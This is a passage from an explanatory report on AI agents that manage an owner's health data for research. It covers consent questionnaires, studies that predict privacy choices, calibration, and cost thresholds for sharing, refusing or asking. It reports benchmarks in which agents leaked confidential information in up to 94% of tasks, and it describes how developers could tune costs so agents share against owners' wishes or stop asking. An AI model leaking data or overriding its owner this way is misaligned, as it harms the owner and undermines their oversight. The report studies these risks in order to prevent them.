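The following questions turn these findings into rules. The possible answers are "yes", "no" or "ask me" where that makes sense, and none is preselected. The right-hand column shows the rules our owner's answers might produce.

| Question | Rule for this owner |
|---|---|
| Who may use your health data for research: universities, non-profits, government, companies? | Universities and non-profits yes, government ask, companies no |
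| For which purposes: your own conditions, other diseases, planning health services, developing AI, ancestry? | Diabetes yes, everything else ask |
| Which parts of your record need a separate yes? (The agent lists what is there.) | Mental health and location |
| Which of these nine samples of your data may I send without checking with you? | Full glucose readings, but no birth date or postcode |
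| If a study needs something you keep private, should I ask you or leave it out? | Ask, and explain why the study needs it |
| Do you want to take part even when your record makes little difference? | Yes, for diabetes |
| If you don't reply, should I ask again or refuse? | Remind once, then offer only what the other rules allow |
| When should we go through these answers again? | Every year, and after a new diagnosis |
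| If you can no longer decide, who should decide for you? | Their sister |

The agent should then test the rules on two invented requests, one they would approve and one they would refuse, and ask the owner whether both decisions are right. Because the requests are invented, a mistake at this stage does no harm.

The script leaves "share anyway" off the list for unanswered requests because the agent would then release data that the owner had asked to be consulted about. For examples of what could go wrong, the agent might draw on *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, a survey of about 1,560 people. In it, 64.7% were very concerned that someone could still identify them in the data, and 42.7% were very concerned that the data could go to research they didn't approve of. An owner can object to a study even if it carries no risk to them, so the agent should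 ask what kinds of research, if any, they would not want to support.

For request A, these rules let the agent prepare the readings and the diabetes prescriptions straight away. It then only needs to ask whether it may include the owner's antidepressant prescriptions, explaining that the study compares people who take antidepressants with people who don't. Answering this takes the owner much less time than reading the whole request.

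### Whether a correct guess respects the owner

Medical ethicists have debated a similar question about patients who cannot speak for themselves. Doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, but a 2006 review of 16 studies found that relatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would estimate what a patient wants from the preferences of people with similar characteristics. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and past decisions.

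Supporters argue that such a program respects the patient's autonomy when it predicts correctly, because the patient gets the treatment they would have chosen. A loving relative who guesses wrong does not achieve that.

One objection is that the predictor may reach the right answer for reasons unrelated to the patient. Nathaniel Sharadin compared this in 2018 to convicting someone on statistics alone. If an agent shares the owner's records because 78% of Australian participants would have, it has not responded to anything the owner thinks or values. E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler defended the predictor in 2022 against this and other objections based on autonomy. An unconscious patient cannot choose, but following their probable preferences is still one way to respect them. The personalised version also answers part of Sharadin's objection, because its evidence comes from the patient.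 But it needs access to a lot of private writing, which a privacy-minded owner may dislike more than request A.

Jakob Mainz also objected in 2023 that some people may not want a program to predict their preferences, even accurately. The obvious reply is to ask them while they can still answer. For a data agent, the script's "ask me" option does this.

A further objection is that people value making a choice as well as getting the result. Somebody who picks a charity each Christmas might be disappointed to find that software had already donated to the one they would have chosen.

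These objections are stronger against a data agent than against the medical predictor, because the agent's owner is conscious and can be reached by phone. The case for the predictor rests on comparing it with a relative's guess, but the alternative to the agent's prediction is to ask the owner, which is more accurate and lets the owner make the choice. Doctors also can't avoid making a treatment decision for an unconscious patient, whereas the university behind request A can usually wait a week.

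The agent can still legitimately use prediction to decide which requests to show first, to draft an answer for the owner to confirm, or to handle minor matters that the owner has told it to guess about. In the last case the owner has chosen the method, which answers the ethical objections more fully than it satisfies the legal definition of consent.

### When the owner changes

Preferences change, so rules an owner set earlier may no longer match what they want. In Latvia, the share of people willing to contribute to a biobank rose from 25.8% in 2010 to 40.7% in 2019, according to *Public awareness of and attitudes towards research biobanks in Latvia*. Opinion can change much faster. British support for the NHS working with drug companies fell from 48% to 42% between early spring and May 2026. These surveys used different respondents each time, so they can't show how many individuals changed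 their minds.

The Australian project followed individuals, and only 282 of the 4,288 people who had set preferences ever changed them, most often from "unsure" to "yes". They made most of the changes within an hour of their first answers, but 42 people revised their answers within a week of receiving their genetic test results, and another 43 did so after an email announced that the portal would soon close. Only one person made changes in the week after a large data breach at an Australian health insurer.

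The agent therefore can't rely on owners to update their rules unprompted. It should ask again after events that might change what they want, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a leak from a pool that holds their data. A newly ill owner may be desperate to help research or may suddenly fear losing their job. If they give a sweeping new permission on the day of a diagnosis, the agent should ask them to confirm it a few weeks later, and act on it before then only if a study can't wait.

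Very low blood sugar can cause confusion that lasts only minutes. This owner's glucose monitor would detect the low blood sugar, so the agent should postpone its questions until the readings recover. It should not postpone them because of the owner's depression, since most people with depression can make their own decisions and a diagnosis alone is weak evidence of whether someone can.

If the owner is a child, a parent usually operates the agent, but the child may not share the parent's preferences. A parent may love the idea of research and have a daughter who will hate having been part of it. The agent should favour low-risk contributions that she can later withdraw, and should involve her more as she grows up. When she becomes an adult, the parent's rules should expire and she should receive a list of everything the agent has shared. Teenagers need extra care, because a request that mentions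 a 15-year-old's antidepressants could reveal them to a parent who didn't know.

An owner who develops dementia may permanently lose the ability to decide. Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1990s that the wishes people expressed while competent should govern their later care, and Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the interests of the present person to the wishes of someone who no longer exists. For records already in a store, Dworkin's view seems the better guide. Someone with advanced dementia is unlikely to notice a diabetes study using their old readings, and the study may still matter a great deal to the person they were. A preference predictor also fits best here, as a help to the sister the owner named. Request B is different because it needs new data every day. If wearing a tracker or answering questions about symptoms distresses the owner, the sister should be able to stop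 the collection, whatever the owner agreed to years before.

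## Predicting the owner's answer and knowing when to ask

The rules an agent draws from its owner's answers have gaps, however carefully the owner answers. For example, they may allow diabetes research at universities but not cover a study that a university runs jointly with a drug company, or a request that includes sleep recordings, which nobody thought to mention. The agent then has to predict the owner's answer or ask for it. Researchers have tested such predictions on real people's privacy choices, mostly in everyday tasks such as booking a flight.

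Attempts to predict an owner's privacy choices are older than language models. Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* how early privacy assistants grouped phone users who had made similar choices about app permissions, then used each group's profile to choose settings for its members. Later assistants predicted individual permissions from details such as the app and the type of data, or followed handwritten rules. Rules for one field rarely worked in another, and the statistical methods needed many people to upload their choices to one place. The assistants also handled few types of data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point to notable studies that covered only 15 broad types, and adding a new type meant retraining the model. A language model can at least attempt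 a prediction for a type of data it has no examples of.

### Learning from the owner and from similar people

Wu and colleagues first collected decisions to learn from, using a website where 205 people in the United States imagined training a personal assistant. In each of 20 scenarios, such as a request to book a flight, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular items of data with a particular tool. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never".

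The program combines two methods. A language model predicts the user's next decision from their earlier decisions, age group, education and attitude to privacy. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, makes a separate prediction from the choices of people who have decided similarly. The program gives the language model only the most reliable of these separate predictions, which cover 35% of requests. The language model then produces an answer and a confidence score.

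The program was right 85.1% of the time. When it predicted that the user would share, it was right 92.8% of the time (its precision). Its accuracy was 66.9% without any earlier decisions from the user and 77.7% with the user's decisions from one to four scenarios.

Wu and colleagues scored only the "always" and "never" answers, and 5,244 of those 7,563 answers were "always". A program that shared everything would therefore have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than their program was without a history. Their program was still much safer. It would have released 30.6% of the data that users wanted to withhold without a history and 15.2% with a full one, while a program that shared everything would have released all of it.

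Accuracy rises to 94.4% if the program acts only when its confidence score is at least 0.91, but it then decides just 25.9% of the requests and leaves the rest to the user. Even that share overstates how much work it saves, because the test left out the two "ask me next time" answers, which made up more than half of what participants chose. If the program had correctly passed all of those requests to the user, it would have decided only about one request in nine itself, but the study did not test whether it could recognise them.

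The participants' answers were also sometimes poorly informed. When they wrongly believed that a task needed an item of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. An agent that predicted those answers perfectly would repeat the mistake rather than follow the owner's informed preference.

### Starting with little or no history

A new owner has no past decisions to learn from, so a developer might ask about their general attitude to privacy instead. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well this works, using data on 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including that of Wu and colleagues. It gave nine language models facts about each person's experience with AI and attitude to privacy, then had the models predict how the person had answered questions about sharing data.

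The best model was right 40.4% of the time. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this was better than chance, but the models averaged about 35% even with no information about the person. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference. The four models that Flemings and Annavaram compared by subject all did worst on medical consultations with chatbots. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, which matters because they may well be among the first to use a data agent.

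Past decisions are more useful. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built on the earlier test in which people judged nine versions of each message. The researchers gave language models the versions a person had accepted in six situations and had the models predict that person's answers in another. GPT-5.4 was right 72.5% of the time. Accuracy was higher in Wu's test, at 85.1%, but people in *CIDER* accepted only half of the versions, so 72.5% is a bigger improvement over always giving the same answer. For most models, the extra history affected wrongful releases and wrongful refusals unevenly, at least for some versions of the message. A developer who tracks only overall accuracy could miss an increase in the more harmful kind of mistake.

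An owner can't easily check a long list of past decisions for signs that the agent has misunderstood them. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn such a list into a short description of the person. The system tests the description against the person's known answers and revises it when the predictions are wrong. An owner could read that they "share health data with universities but distrust companies" and correct the description if it is wrong. The descriptions predicted up to 87% of answers to a set of questions about smart-home assistants. Descriptions based on one survey also predicted the overall results of another when the two were a few years apart, but did worse when the gap was nearly a decade.

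### When an earlier answer settles a new request

Flemings, Yi and their colleagues take a more cautious approach in a system called ARIEL. It reuses an earlier decision only if that decision logically implies an answer to the new request, and otherwise asks the user.

Their example is a bank that wants part of a customer's US social security number. The customer has already approved sharing the full number with the same bank to open an account. Part of the number reveals less than all of it, so the earlier approval implies approval of the new request. Approving only part of the number would not imply approval to share all of it, so ARIEL would ask. Someone who refused to share part of the number would presumably also refuse to share all of it.

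To apply this rule, ARIEL describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity. A language model uses the user's past decisions and general social norms to arrange each parameter's possible values in levels. It ranks data from least to most sensitive and recipients from most to least trusted, and it also ranks senders and the purposes and conditions of sharing. ARIEL then looks for earlier requests that differ from the new one in at most one parameter. If several of them imply an answer, ARIEL follows the majority. It asks the user if there is a tie or no earlier request applies.

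Suppose the owner has let a university's diabetes study use their daily average glucose levels inside a secure processing environment. The rule would treat later requests like this:

| New request | Difference from the approved one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly averages, same study and conditions | Less detailed data | Share |
| A reading every five minutes, same study and conditions | More detailed data | Ask |
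| Daily averages for the same study, as a download | Weaker safeguards | Ask |
| Daily averages for a drug company's pricing study | New recipient and new purpose | Ask |

This depends on the sensitivity levels being right. The top level in Flemings and colleagues' sample ranking is "highly sensitive health and medical data". If glucose readings and antidepressant prescriptions both belong there, ARIEL treats them as equally sensitive, so a yes to sharing the readings implies a yes to sharing the prescriptions. A health agent would need several levels within medical data, and the owner should check their order. Even then, a single order may not be enough, because someone might be more comfortable with their sister knowing about their depression than with their employer knowing, and feel the opposite about their salary.

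For request B, the rule could save the owner a lot of work. Once they had agreed to the first day's sharing, the agent would apply that answer to the same request each later day until the agency changed its terms. But the five parameters don't record changes in the owner's life. If a friend hiding from a violent ex-husband moved in on day 20, an agent following the rule would keep sharing the location.

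### How much of the improvement comes from asking

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing sets of survey answers, one about data that smart-home assistants pass to other people and companies, and one about information about students. ARIEL used 60 earlier answers from each person to predict ten more, for 500 people in the first set and 302 in the second. The researchers ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small model, Gemma 3 4B. For comparison, they gave the same models either general privacy norms or the person's earlier answers without ARIEL's rules. In one version of the test with earlier answers, the model could reply "undetermined".

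The headline result came from GPT-5 on the student data. The F1 score for sharing that users considered appropriate was 74.4% for the version with "undetermined" and 84.8% for ARIEL. ARIEL thus cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 40.6%, from 25.6 points to 15.2.

However, ARIEL left 47% of those requests to the user, while the other version left only 2%. On the smart-home data, ARIEL with GPT-5 left 24%. A system that skips the hard questions will naturally score better on the rest. On just the student requests that ARIEL answered, GPT-5 without ARIEL's rules scored 82.0%, so the rules cut the shortfall from 100% by only about 16%, from 18.0 points to 15.2.

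ARIEL's main strength is identifying requests it can't settle. On the student requests that ARIEL left to the owner, GPT-5 without the rules scored only 65.3%, so those were harder. ARIEL can also show the owner which earlier answer it relied on, so the owner can correct the decision if the comparison was wrong.

The researchers examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes on the smart-home data. Ten came from badly ordered levels, often because a recipient such as "housemates" had appeared only once or twice in the user's history. Five came from placing a request at the wrong level, and five from users who contradicted their own earlier answers.

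ARIEL also depends on requests being honest. It relies on other software to check who is asking and to block hidden instructions. A company that described a marketing project as "diabetes research" could take advantage of the owner's earlier yes to a university, so the checks on the request and the pool have to come before the prediction.

### Whether the agent's confidence means anything

An agent that decides when to ask the owner needs a reliable confidence score. The score is calibrated if predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. To check this, a developer records each prediction before the owner answers, groups the predictions by confidence, and counts how many in each group were right. If those at 90% are right only 75% of the time, the developer can correct the score to 75%.

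Calibration alone does not make an agent useful. In Wu's test, a program that gave every request a 69% chance of approval would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but it could not have distinguished requests the user would approve from those they would refuse.

A good average can also hide serious errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence, 900 about ordinary data and 100 about mental health data. If 95% of the first group and 45% of the second are right, the agent has made 855 plus 45 correct predictions, or exactly 90%. It looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is wrong more than half the time about mental health data, where a mistake could do the most harm.

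Wu's results vary in a similar way. The program was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, but it was right only 63.6% of the time about employment details and 59.1% of the time about payment details. With payment details it was mostly too cautious, refusing 87.5% of the sharing that users would have allowed. With employment details it also made the opposite mistake, releasing 28.6% of what users would have withheld. It was right 87.1% of the time about health and fitness as a whole, but that category ranges from workout tracking to hospital bookings, so the figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on psychiatric prescriptions.

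Accuracy also varied from person to person, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. It was 49.0% for one user who readily shared data for travel and health but usually refused for shopping and finance. Collaborative filtering probably contributed to this gap, because the language model tended to follow its recommendations even when they were wrong, and they were wrong more often for the worst-predicted users. An owner who is willing to publish their genome but keeps their prescriptions secret resembles few other people, so the choices of "similar" users may mislead the agent.

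Developers should therefore check calibration separately for each sensitive kind of data and for owners with unusual combinations of preferences. They can't do this reliably from one owner's history. An agent that has been right about all 20 of an owner's research decisions could still have a true error rate of nearly 14%, at the 95% confidence level. It would have to use evidence from other owners, and ask its owner more often when that owner doesn't fit their pattern.

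### Choosing the moments to ask

An owner who has to approve everything may stop paying attention. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people. Each person gave an AI agent real personal information, including things they wanted to keep from the others in a group chat. The agent then took part in the chat for them, discussing either a work project or a family trip. The researchers varied how much of the information the agent could see and whether it needed approval for every message, asked only when a second AI model detected something sensitive, or sent everything by itself.

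When the agent could see everything, people whose agent asked only about sensitive messages were less worried about privacy and trusted it more than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they had fewer chances to intervene. People whose agent never asked felt about the same as those who approved every message.

The occasional questions may also have helped people notice leaks. Among people whose agent asked occasionally, 68% correctly recognised whether it had disclosed private information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those whose agent never asked. With about 150 people in each group, the difference between 68% and 62% could easily be due to chance.

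However, people's trust in an agent is not evidence that it is safe. The model that checked for sensitive information raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed about one in six disclosures. Because the agent asked only about the risks it detected, the setup that people trusted more than approving every message sent some private information without asking them.

*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a similar division of work for website consent requests. The agent would start with a short questionnaire about the user's motivation and knowledge of privacy, handle routine choices, and quote the parts of a privacy policy that support its reading. If the policy was vague or the risk was high, it would explain the problem and ask the user. It could also suggest a different website when even the minimum consent looked too risky. Freiberger calls the agent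 a decision-support tool rather than a legal proxy, which fits the EU's rules on consent, and wants the user's profile to stay on their own device. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. Given the PrivacySIM results, a general profile seems a weak basis for decisions about medical data, so the agent would need to learn from real decisions soon after setup.

Questions can also help the agent learn. *EgoVeil* (2026) studied privacy in video from wearable cameras, using simulated user replies. Its system could ask about only 5% of cases, and it made better predictions later when it chose those cases itself than when another method chose the same number.

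An agent that asks only when it is unsure never finds out about its confident mistakes. It should occasionally ask about a randomly chosen request it is confident about, and hold the data back until the owner replies. The ARIEL paper suggests similar periodic checks to detect changes in the owner's preferences. One such question for every 20 confident decisions would add little work for the owner.

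### Agents that leak data while doing something else

An agent can decide correctly and still disclose the wrong thing while carrying out the decision. For instance, it might leave antidepressants off the prescription list but mention the owner's depression in the covering message. Several 2026 benchmarks measure this kind of mistake.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across simulated email, calendars, documents and other applications. In one task, an agent included a confidential background check in an update to a hiring manager about a job candidate. The share of tasks with at least one such leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so a high completion rate did not prevent leaks.

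These rates don't show how often agents leak in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the instructions to get agents to disclose too much, for example by asking for a briefing that somebody could understand without other documents. They kept only the tasks on which a separate test agent had leaked something. The comparisons between agents are more informative. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of tasks in one framework and 45.0% in another, so the software around a model made a clear difference. Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single clean run is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

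The agents were more careful with obviously sensitive information. They leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences, and they broke the rules on health data less often than the general rules on personal data. This caution helps protect a file labelled "psychiatric prescriptions", but is less help with a calendar entry that shows the owner at the same address every Tuesday afternoon.

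*CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on office tasks and found violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. Agents that passed on more of the information a task needed also tended to leak more. A data agent can partly avoid this trade-off by having the language model propose what to share and a simpler program send only the approved files. The program should also write any covering message from a fixed template.

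### From everyday tasks to research contributions

In most of these tests, sharing data helps the user get something they want. Someone who gives a travel site their passport number gets a ticket within minutes. The owner who accepts request A may hear nothing for years, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. Someone's willingness to share data to book a flight is therefore weak evidence that they would contribute data to a diabetes study.

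Even in health care, people distinguish between uses of their information. The older adults in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) were generally more comfortable with an assistant using their information to support them than with its passing that information to clinicians or caregivers. Those recipients were involved in their care, whereas the researchers behind request A are strangers. People's willingness to delegate also varies. In *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 people and found the least acceptance of AI delegates in intimate and personal situations.

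Research requests are also rare: an owner may make dozens of decisions about apps in a month but receive only a few study invitations in a year. With 20 earlier answers instead of 60, ARIEL still predicted fairly well but could settle far fewer requests. A new study usually has both a new recipient and a new purpose, so ARIEL's comparison would fail unless the agent grouped them into broad categories such as "universities" and "diabetes research". The owner's answers about invented requests and sample data could provide a starting history, though people may answer differently when their real data is about to be shared.

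A program's precision also falls when people say yes less often. In the Australian genetic screening project, only 33.7% of the people who stated a preference allowed commercial use. If Wu's program made each kind of error at the same rate on such requests as in its original test, about 26% of its releases would be wrongful, up from 7%.

The evidence therefore supports using predictions to sort requests and draft answers, but not to release medical records for research. For request B, the agent has no comparable decision to rely on, so it should ask the owner on the first day.

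A better test would need a dataset that does not seem to exist yet. It would follow several thousand people for at least a year as they received real study invitations, and record:

- the full request, including who would profit and how the pool protects the data;
- the agent's prediction and confidence, saved before the person answered;
- the person's first answer, including "ask me" and offers to share only part of the data;
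- a second answer some days later, after someone had explained the risks and checked that the person understood them;
- what the person actually shared, and whether they later withdrew or regretted it.

The second answer would be closer to the informed preference. Researchers could also ask some participants again without explaining anything, to measure how often people simply change their minds. This matters because no agent can reliably predict an answer that its owner would not repeat.

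The dataset should oversample people with stigmatized conditions and people who make unusual choices, because an ordinary sample would contain too few of either. If an agent wrongly released mental health data in 5% of the cases where the owner would refuse, researchers would need about 500 such refusals, each from a different person, to measure that rate to within two percentage points. The records would be very sensitive because they would show what people wanted to hide and from whom. Researchers could keep them in a secure processing environment and let developers send their agents there for testing.

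## Deciding whether to share, refuse, ask or offer less

Without that kind of evidence, an agent has to act on predictions it can't fully trust. How sure it needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be and how much trouble it is to ask the owner. The agent should first refuse any request that the law or the owner's rules forbid, and any request where the pool has failed a check. For the rest, it can compare the expected loss from each choice.

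### Four quantities

The calculation uses p, the chance that the informed owner would agree, and three numbers for how bad a wrongful release, a wrongful refusal and asking the owner would each be. For request A, suppose these numbers are 100, 5 and 1. Only their ratios matter, so one wrongful release is as bad as 20 wrongful refusals or 100 questions.

| Choice | Expected cost | Request A if p = 0.9 |
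|---|---|---|
| Share | (1 − p) × release cost | 10 |
| Refuse | p × refusal cost | 4.5 |
| Ask | Asking cost | 1 |

Sharing has a lower expected loss than asking when (1 − p) × 100 is below 1, which means p is above 0.99. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when p × 5 is below 1, which means p is below 0.20. Between those values, the agent should ask.

Eric Horvitz had already argued in 1999 that software should weigh costs and probabilities when deciding whether to act or involve its user (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026, *When Should AI Agents Ask?*). *PACT* (2026) uses nearly the same rule for household-style robot assistance. The robot asks if the chance that it needs help exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. With request A's costs, an agent following this rule would ask whenever the chance of a wrongful release is above 1%.

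The permission predictor that Wu and colleagues built falls well short of this. Its precision is 92.8%, so the expected loss from a release would be 7.2, compared with 1 for asking. Some of its individual predictions may be more than 99% reliable, but a developer would need about 300 correct ones in a row to show this with 95% confidence. An owner who receives five study invitations a year would take 60 years to provide them.

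The loss from a wrong refusal does not affect the threshold for sharing. If it rises from 5 to 50 because the study is unusually valuable, the agent should refuse only when p is below 0.02, but it still needs p to be at least 0.99 to share. So while the owner can answer, an agent that values research more highly should ask more often, but it should not share on weaker evidence.

### Changing the form of access

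The release cost of 100 applies when ten years of records go to the university's secure environment. The agent could instead offer to keep the records in the owner's store, let the university send a query that the agent has approved, and release only the result. If this cuts the release cost to 5, the sharing threshold falls to 0.80, and a prediction with a 92.8% chance of being right would meet it.

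That is a large change, and there are two reasons to be careful with it. On requests that most people refuse, the predictor's precision might be nearer 74%, which is below even the new threshold. The release cost may also not fall as far as 5. Part of the wrong is that the owner ends up in a study they would have refused to join, and this is equally true wherever the records are. If that part alone is worth 20, the threshold can't drop below 0.95. (Where the university relies on consent under EU law, these numbers apply only to sharing that a recorded instruction already permits.)

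A query also protects the owner only if its result doesn't expose the owner's information. A request for the average glucose level, run on one person's store, returns that person's own average. The pool therefore has to combine results from many stores before any researcher sees them, or each store has to add noise to its result before sending it. In the design by Spadea and colleagues, software next to the store trains a model on the owner's data, limits how much that data can change the model, and adds noise to the changes before sending them out. This is a form of federated analysis, in which the computation runs where the data is stored.

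The forms of access differ most in what the owner can undo later:

| Form of access | What the owner can still stop | What the owner cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | New deliveries | Anything the recipient does with the copy, unless it really deletes it |
| A secure environment | Further analysis of the records there | Results and files that have already left |
| Federated analysis | Every later query | Earlier results and models |
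| Noisy aggregates | Inclusion in later releases | Published figures, although these reveal little about one person |
| Fewer fields | Whatever the chosen form allows | Only what was in the shared fields |
| A time limit | Access after the end date | Everything learned before it |

An agent can combine a time limit or a smaller set of fields with any of the other forms. A time limit is least useful when the recipient gets a copy, because they have the whole file on the first day.

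These protections make data less useful to researchers. In the test of financial distress, the federated model scored 71.4% on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person in distress above a random person who is not. A model trained on all the data in one place scored 74.1%. That gap would be acceptable for many studies, but some work can't be done under such restrictions at all. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Louise Thomas, who studies medical images, says that developing new ways to analyse scans can take months of computing and isn't feasible on UK Biobank's platform. About 200 institutions had exemptions that let them keep downloading data, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). John Danesh, an epidemiologist who sits on the biobank's access committee, adds that the downsides of restricting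 access are "rarely visible". An agent that insists on queries should therefore ask the researchers whether they can answer their question with queries, because a contribution they can't use helps them little more than a refusal would.

### Offering less

A smaller offer has its own p and its own loss from release. Suppose the agent estimates a 60% chance that the owner would approve the full version of request A, which includes antidepressants. The loss would be 1 for asking, 40 for sharing everything and at least 3 for refusing everything.

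The agent could instead offer only the glucose readings and diabetes drugs. If p for this offer is 0.98 and a wrongful release counts as a loss of 20, the expected loss from a release is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4. If leaving out the antidepressants counts as a loss of 2 to the study whenever the owner would have shared everything, it adds 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, for a total of 1.6.

Asking is therefore still the best choice, and the smaller offer is the best fallback if no answer comes before the study closes. Our owner chose this at setup, telling the agent to remind them once and then offer only what the other rules allow.

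Saying "not yet" to request A does almost no harm while the study is still recruiting, because the agent can say yes next week, but it can't take back a released record. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that handing a decision over in time is more valuable when early errors are irreversible.

### When nobody can reach the owner

Request B arrives while the owner is on a flight, or in hospital and unconscious. Asking is no longer an option, so the agent compares only sharing and refusing. Sharing has the lower expected cost if

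p > release cost ÷ (release cost + refusal cost)

With costs of 100 for sharing and 5 for refusing, p has to exceed 100/105, or about 95%, for the agent to share. The refusal cost now affects the threshold for sharing. If somebody raises it to 50 because the data could help control an outbreak, the threshold falls to 100/150, or about 67%.

If the owner decided during setup that helping in an epidemic matters enough to set the penalty for refusing at 50, the agent is following the owner's values. If the developer or the health agency chose that number, they have replaced the owner's view of the public benefit with their own, which a loyal agent may not do. Among a million unreachable owners with p = 0.8, raising the penalty from 5 to 50 would switch every agent from refusing to sharing, and the agents would release the movements of 200,000 people who would have said no.

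A release cost of 100 is also probably too low for request B, because the owner is about 30 times as likely to be identified in it as in request A. Raising the release cost to 1,000 puts the threshold back at 95%, even with a refusal cost of 50.

An agent that shares one day at a time needs a higher p for the first day than it would need to share all 90 days at once. The first night's location already shows where the owner lives, so most of the privacy loss comes at the start, while the benefit builds up over the whole period. If both were spread evenly across the 90 days, the threshold would stay the same. It is usually better to hold the data for a day and keep trying to reach the owner, unless the agency needs the earliest days most.

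Our owner said that location data always needs a separate yes, so the agent withholds it whatever the value of p. If the owner is unconscious, the agent can ask the sister they named. Other owners could prepare for this by recording an emergency instruction, such as "in an outbreak, share my symptoms and my district, but not my coordinates".

The compromise that the Council of the EU set out required national laws that override the European opt-out to be proportionate and to respect the essence of fundamental rights, but a number in an app's settings doesn't have to meet these requirements.

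### The costs are invented

Nobody can measure the harm of a wrongful release directly, but the owner can weigh it against missing a good study. Most people could answer the question "How many good studies would you be willing to miss to avoid one release you would have refused?", and an answer of 20 gives the ratio used here.

The developer can then change each cost and see whether the decision changes:

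| Costs for request A | Share if p is above | Refuse if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| As before (100, 5 and 1) | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Release cost 20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Release cost 500 | 0.998 | 0.20 |
| Refusal cost 50 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Asking cost 3 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Asking cost 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At p = 0.9, the agent asks in every row except the last, where it refuses. It never shares, so whether the release cost is 20 or 500 makes no difference to this request. At p = 0.96, the agent would share if the release cost were 20 but ask if it were 100. If reasonable values for the release cost lead to different choices, the agent should ask.

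The asking cost deserves the most attention. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tests a similar rule on robots that diagnose their own failures. With an asking cost of 3, a robot should ask for help if its diagnoses are right less than 59% of the time. At 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. A company that wanted its data agent to run without interruptions could likewise stop it from asking by setting a very high value on its users' time.

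*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes two safeguards that would help here. Developers can register the weights before they see any results, so they can't adjust them later to justify a decision. Or they can report interruptions, privacy losses and errors separately, each with its own limit, instead of combining them into a single number.

### Tired owners approve anything

Owners often don't give an informed answer when asked, although the rule so far assumes they do. Websites have asked for consent so often that people click without reading, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) predicts the same will happen if AI agents ask about every decision.

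The best numbers come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its users to approve commands, and they approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. (Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not protecting their own files.)

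An inattentive owner changes the calculation. Let m be the share of unwanted requests that the owner approves anyway. The expected cost of asking becomes

asking cost + (1 − p) × m × release cost

At p = 0.9, if the owner is as inattentive as those testers (m = 0.864), asking has a loss of 9.6, compared with 10 for sharing without asking and 4.5 for refusing. Asking is better than refusing only if the owner catches at least 65% of the requests they would not want. Asking an inattentive owner therefore creates a record of consent but adds very little protection.

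The approvals are also poor evidence for later predictions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that learned from such approvals would raise its p for similar requests and stop asking about them, so it should give little weight to an approval that took two seconds.

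Asking less often, and about more at once, could help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but seeing a whole plan also lets a person judge its purpose. A data agent could collect research requests into one message a month. Wang and colleagues separate the burden of being interrupted from the burden of answering. If each interruption counts as 0.6 and each answer as 0.4, five separate questions add up to 5, while one message with all five adds up to 2.6. The message shouldn't have an "approve all" button, which would let people approve requests without considering them.

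The agent can also avoid some questions by searching for the answer first, but it should not search indefinitely, because each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner's old messages contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. By the formula in Wang and colleagues' model, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. The agent can send its question while it is still checking the pool, and withdraw the question if the pool fails the check. Other software also needs the owner's attention, so the best order of questions depends on everything that is waiting. In simulations with several agents and one human, Wang and colleagues' method cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

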